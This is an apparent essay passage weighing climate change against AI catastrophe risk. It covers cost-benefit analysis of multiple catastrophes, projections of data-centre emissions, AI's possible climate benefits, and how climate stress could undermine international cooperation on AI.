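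Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven catastrophes. They give a climate catastrophe a 0.4% chance each year, an average loss of 20% of consumption and a prevention cost of 4%. With risk aversion of 2, society would pay 4.8% to avoid it, more than the cost. Yet the best plan prevents five of the others and leaves out climate change and earthquakes. Climate change has a benefit-cost ratio (B/K) of about 1.2, and preventing the other five raises the required ratio to 1.45. With risk aversion of 4, the best plan includes climate change but not bioterrorism or storms. AI isn't among the seven, but if society added an AI catastrophe and chose to prevent it, the required ratio for climate change would rise again.

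Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Donors spend less than 0.002% of world output on AI safety, which is too little to noticeably change what the world can afford to do about warming. Giving up advanced AI altogether would be different, because the cost in lost growth could be enormous.

The effect can also reverse when one of the catastrophes is extinction. The catastrophes Martin and Pindyck first studied leave survivors poorer, so each threat makes protection against the others more valuable. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), adds deaths and finds the same pattern, with the risk of pandemics raising what people would pay to avoid economic disasters. But if everyone dies, nobody is left to benefit from a stable climate. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity before today's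 emission cuts bring any benefit. Cuts that would be worth 100 to later generations if humanity survived are then worth 90 in expectation, and removing the AI risk would raise their value by 11%. With an AI risk of 1%, the gain would be about 1%.

### What AI's electricity does to the climate

The two risks also affect each other physically and politically. Hattiangadi and colleagues base much of their ranking on AI's demand for energy, which they expect to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030.

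A share of electricity seems to have been mistaken for a share of all energy. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses and around 3% of the world's electricity. Electricity makes up about a fifth of the energy people consume, so data centres would use roughly 0.6% of the total, and they do much besides running AI. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency raised its projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours in November 2026.

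In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated data centres' emissions from electricity at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4% of the world total, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). It expected 300 million tonnes by 2035. A 70% rise by 2030 would reach that level five years early. Electricity use would roughly double over the same period, so with that rise, emissions per unit of electricity should fall by about a sixth. The IEA's slides (2025) also gave a higher figure of 500 million tonnes by 2035, or 1.5% of the world's energy emissions.

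Ten years of emissions at 500 million tonnes a year would add about 0.0025°C of warming, or about five weeks of warming at the present pace. Making the chips and constructing the buildings causes further emissions. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede estimates that these could, in the worst case, be about as large as the emissions from running the machines, which would bring the total to about ten weeks of warming.

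Vanderbauwhede's worst case is much more alarming: AI data centres use up the entire global carbon dioxide budget by 2040. That scenario assumes the growth the industry is promoting. The IEA's projection is much lower, and it notes that growth depends on investors' expectations and faces near-term bottlenecks. The budget also has to shrink towards zero by mid-century, so filling it would take less than matching today's emissions. Still, the scenario is a good reason not to extend the reassuring figures far beyond 2035. An economy in which AI did most of the work might use much more electricity than any forecast for 2030 suggests.

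The race for AI could harm the climate more through policy than through its own power use. The IEA projects that data centres will account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. The Star reported that President Trump, hoping to stay ahead of China in AI, had launched a national council to boost electricity production. If fear of losing the race led the United States to keep its emissions a tenth higher than otherwise, it would emit nearly 500 million more tonnes a year, about as much as the IEA's high figure for all the world's data centres.

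### Counting on AI to solve climate change

AI can also reduce emissions. In one trial, pilots on 70 American Airlines flights used Google's AI forecasts to avoid the layers of air where aircraft form contrails, which are ice clouds that trap heat. Satellite images showed 54% less contrail formation than on comparable flights. In Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an investor argues that people working on climate technology should welcome AI for its future benefits.

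AI would have to cut the rest of the world's energy emissions by about 1.5% to cancel out 500 million tonnes from data centres. The IEA thinks AI could cut them by more than that by 2035 if governments and companies remove the barriers to using it. It also warns of rebound effects, in which people use the savings to consume more. If better software makes driving cheaper, people may drive further.

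Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes several considerable barriers to using AI to cut emissions. Policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of global energy demand, and rules that make electricity data openly available cover only 10% of electricity consumption. Data centres are going up much faster than the grids and institutions that would use AI this way.

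A more capable AI would not remove all these obstacles. Solar panels are already cheap, but waiting for a permit or a grid connection often delays solar farms. Economic growth could also offset the gains. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, as in one of Charles Jones's scenarios, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 9% a year to keep total emissions level, compared with around 2% a year in recent decades.

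The largest danger is that governments wait for help that might not come. Suppose they postpone cuts of 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years because they expect AI to make those cuts cheaper. They would emit an extra 10 billion tonnes, twice what data centres' electricity use would emit in a decade at the IEA's high figure. That carbon dioxide would be in the air even if AI did make later cuts cheaper, and if it didn't, governments would have lost ten years. Research into AI for clean energy is well worth funding, but only in addition to cuts that countries can make now.

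### How a hotter world could make AI harder to control

Climate change could make an AI catastrophe more likely because controlling AI depends on cooperation between countries. A government dealing with floods, failed harvests and refugees has fewer officials free to negotiate about AI and less patience with rivals. Food export bans would damage trust between countries that would have to inspect one another's data centres. Leaders of a country in trouble might also take more risks with AI if they thought it could rescue them.

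A small loss of trust can be enough to make a company race. In the earlier example of the AI race, a worried company should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all its rivals will too. With five rivals, each 85% likely to hold back, the chance is 44% and the company holds back. If a food crisis or a trade dispute lowers each rival's likelihood to 80%, the chance falls just below one in three and the company races.

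Climate change could add as much existential risk indirectly, by making an AI catastrophe more likely, as it does directly. If climate stress raised the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%, the increase would equal Ord's estimate of the whole existential risk from climate change, 0.1%. The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the effect.

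Climate change may have only a modest effect on AI risk. In most forecasts, AGI arrives while warming is still between about 1.5 and 2°C, so conflicts caused by 4°C of warming would come too late to disrupt the first agreements on AI. A severe drought or storm could slow AI development by shutting chip factories, which need large amounts of clean water. Rival governments have also cooperated on climate change despite other disagreements. China and the United States announced joint climate goals in 2014, and AI negotiators could use the habits and contacts that such talks create.

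Advanced AI is also a risk factor for climate change. Fake videos and automated propaganda could make it harder for voters to agree on a carbon tax, and a war over AI would leave governments little capacity for climate policy.

### Facts, values and means

Better evidence would narrow some of these disagreements. The main factual dispute concerns what happens after AGI, if it comes, and evidence about that may arrive only with AGI. Hattiangadi and colleagues would have to change their ranking if they accepted even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and cared mainly about extinction. Analysts also disagree about how societies would fare at 5 or 6°C of warming. The size of AI's emissions is an easier factual question, which electricity meters and company reports will largely settle within a few years.

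Other disagreements would remain regardless of the evidence. Prideaux and the Spectator's columnist could accept the same figures for flood deaths and for extinction and still rank the risks differently. One might think that people who are already losing their homes should be helped first, while the other might think that a small chance of everyone dying matters more. People also disagree about how much weight to give future generations, and about responsibility. Many of those whom warming harms most did little to cause it, and some people think this creates a duty that holds however the probabilities compare. McKibben worries that AI undermines meaning, and with it what it is to be human, and this worry doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

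How much weight to give a probability that nobody can measure also depends partly on values. One careful person may treat an expert's guess of 1% much like a measured frequency of 1%, while another discounts it heavily. More data would help only if it replaced the guess with a measurement.

Many apparent disputes about priorities are about who should do what. Suppose an hour of skilled work on AI safety does ten times as much good as an hour of skilled work on the climate. A climate modeller who would be only a twentieth as productive in AI safety would do half as much good there, so she should stay in her field, while a specialist in computer security should probably move to AI safety. People also don't simply work on whatever they consider most important. According to Katzenstein, scholars of international relations largely agree that climate change is the world's most important issue,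 but fewer than 3% of about 4,000 surveyed called it their main area of research.

Governments differ even more than individuals in how much they can influence each risk. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific island state, has a voice in climate negotiations but almost no influence over AI companies. The Netherlands is also vulnerable to rising seas, with about a quarter of its land below sea level. But it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so a Dutch decision about export licences could affect the pace of AI far more than Dutch emission cuts could affect global temperature.
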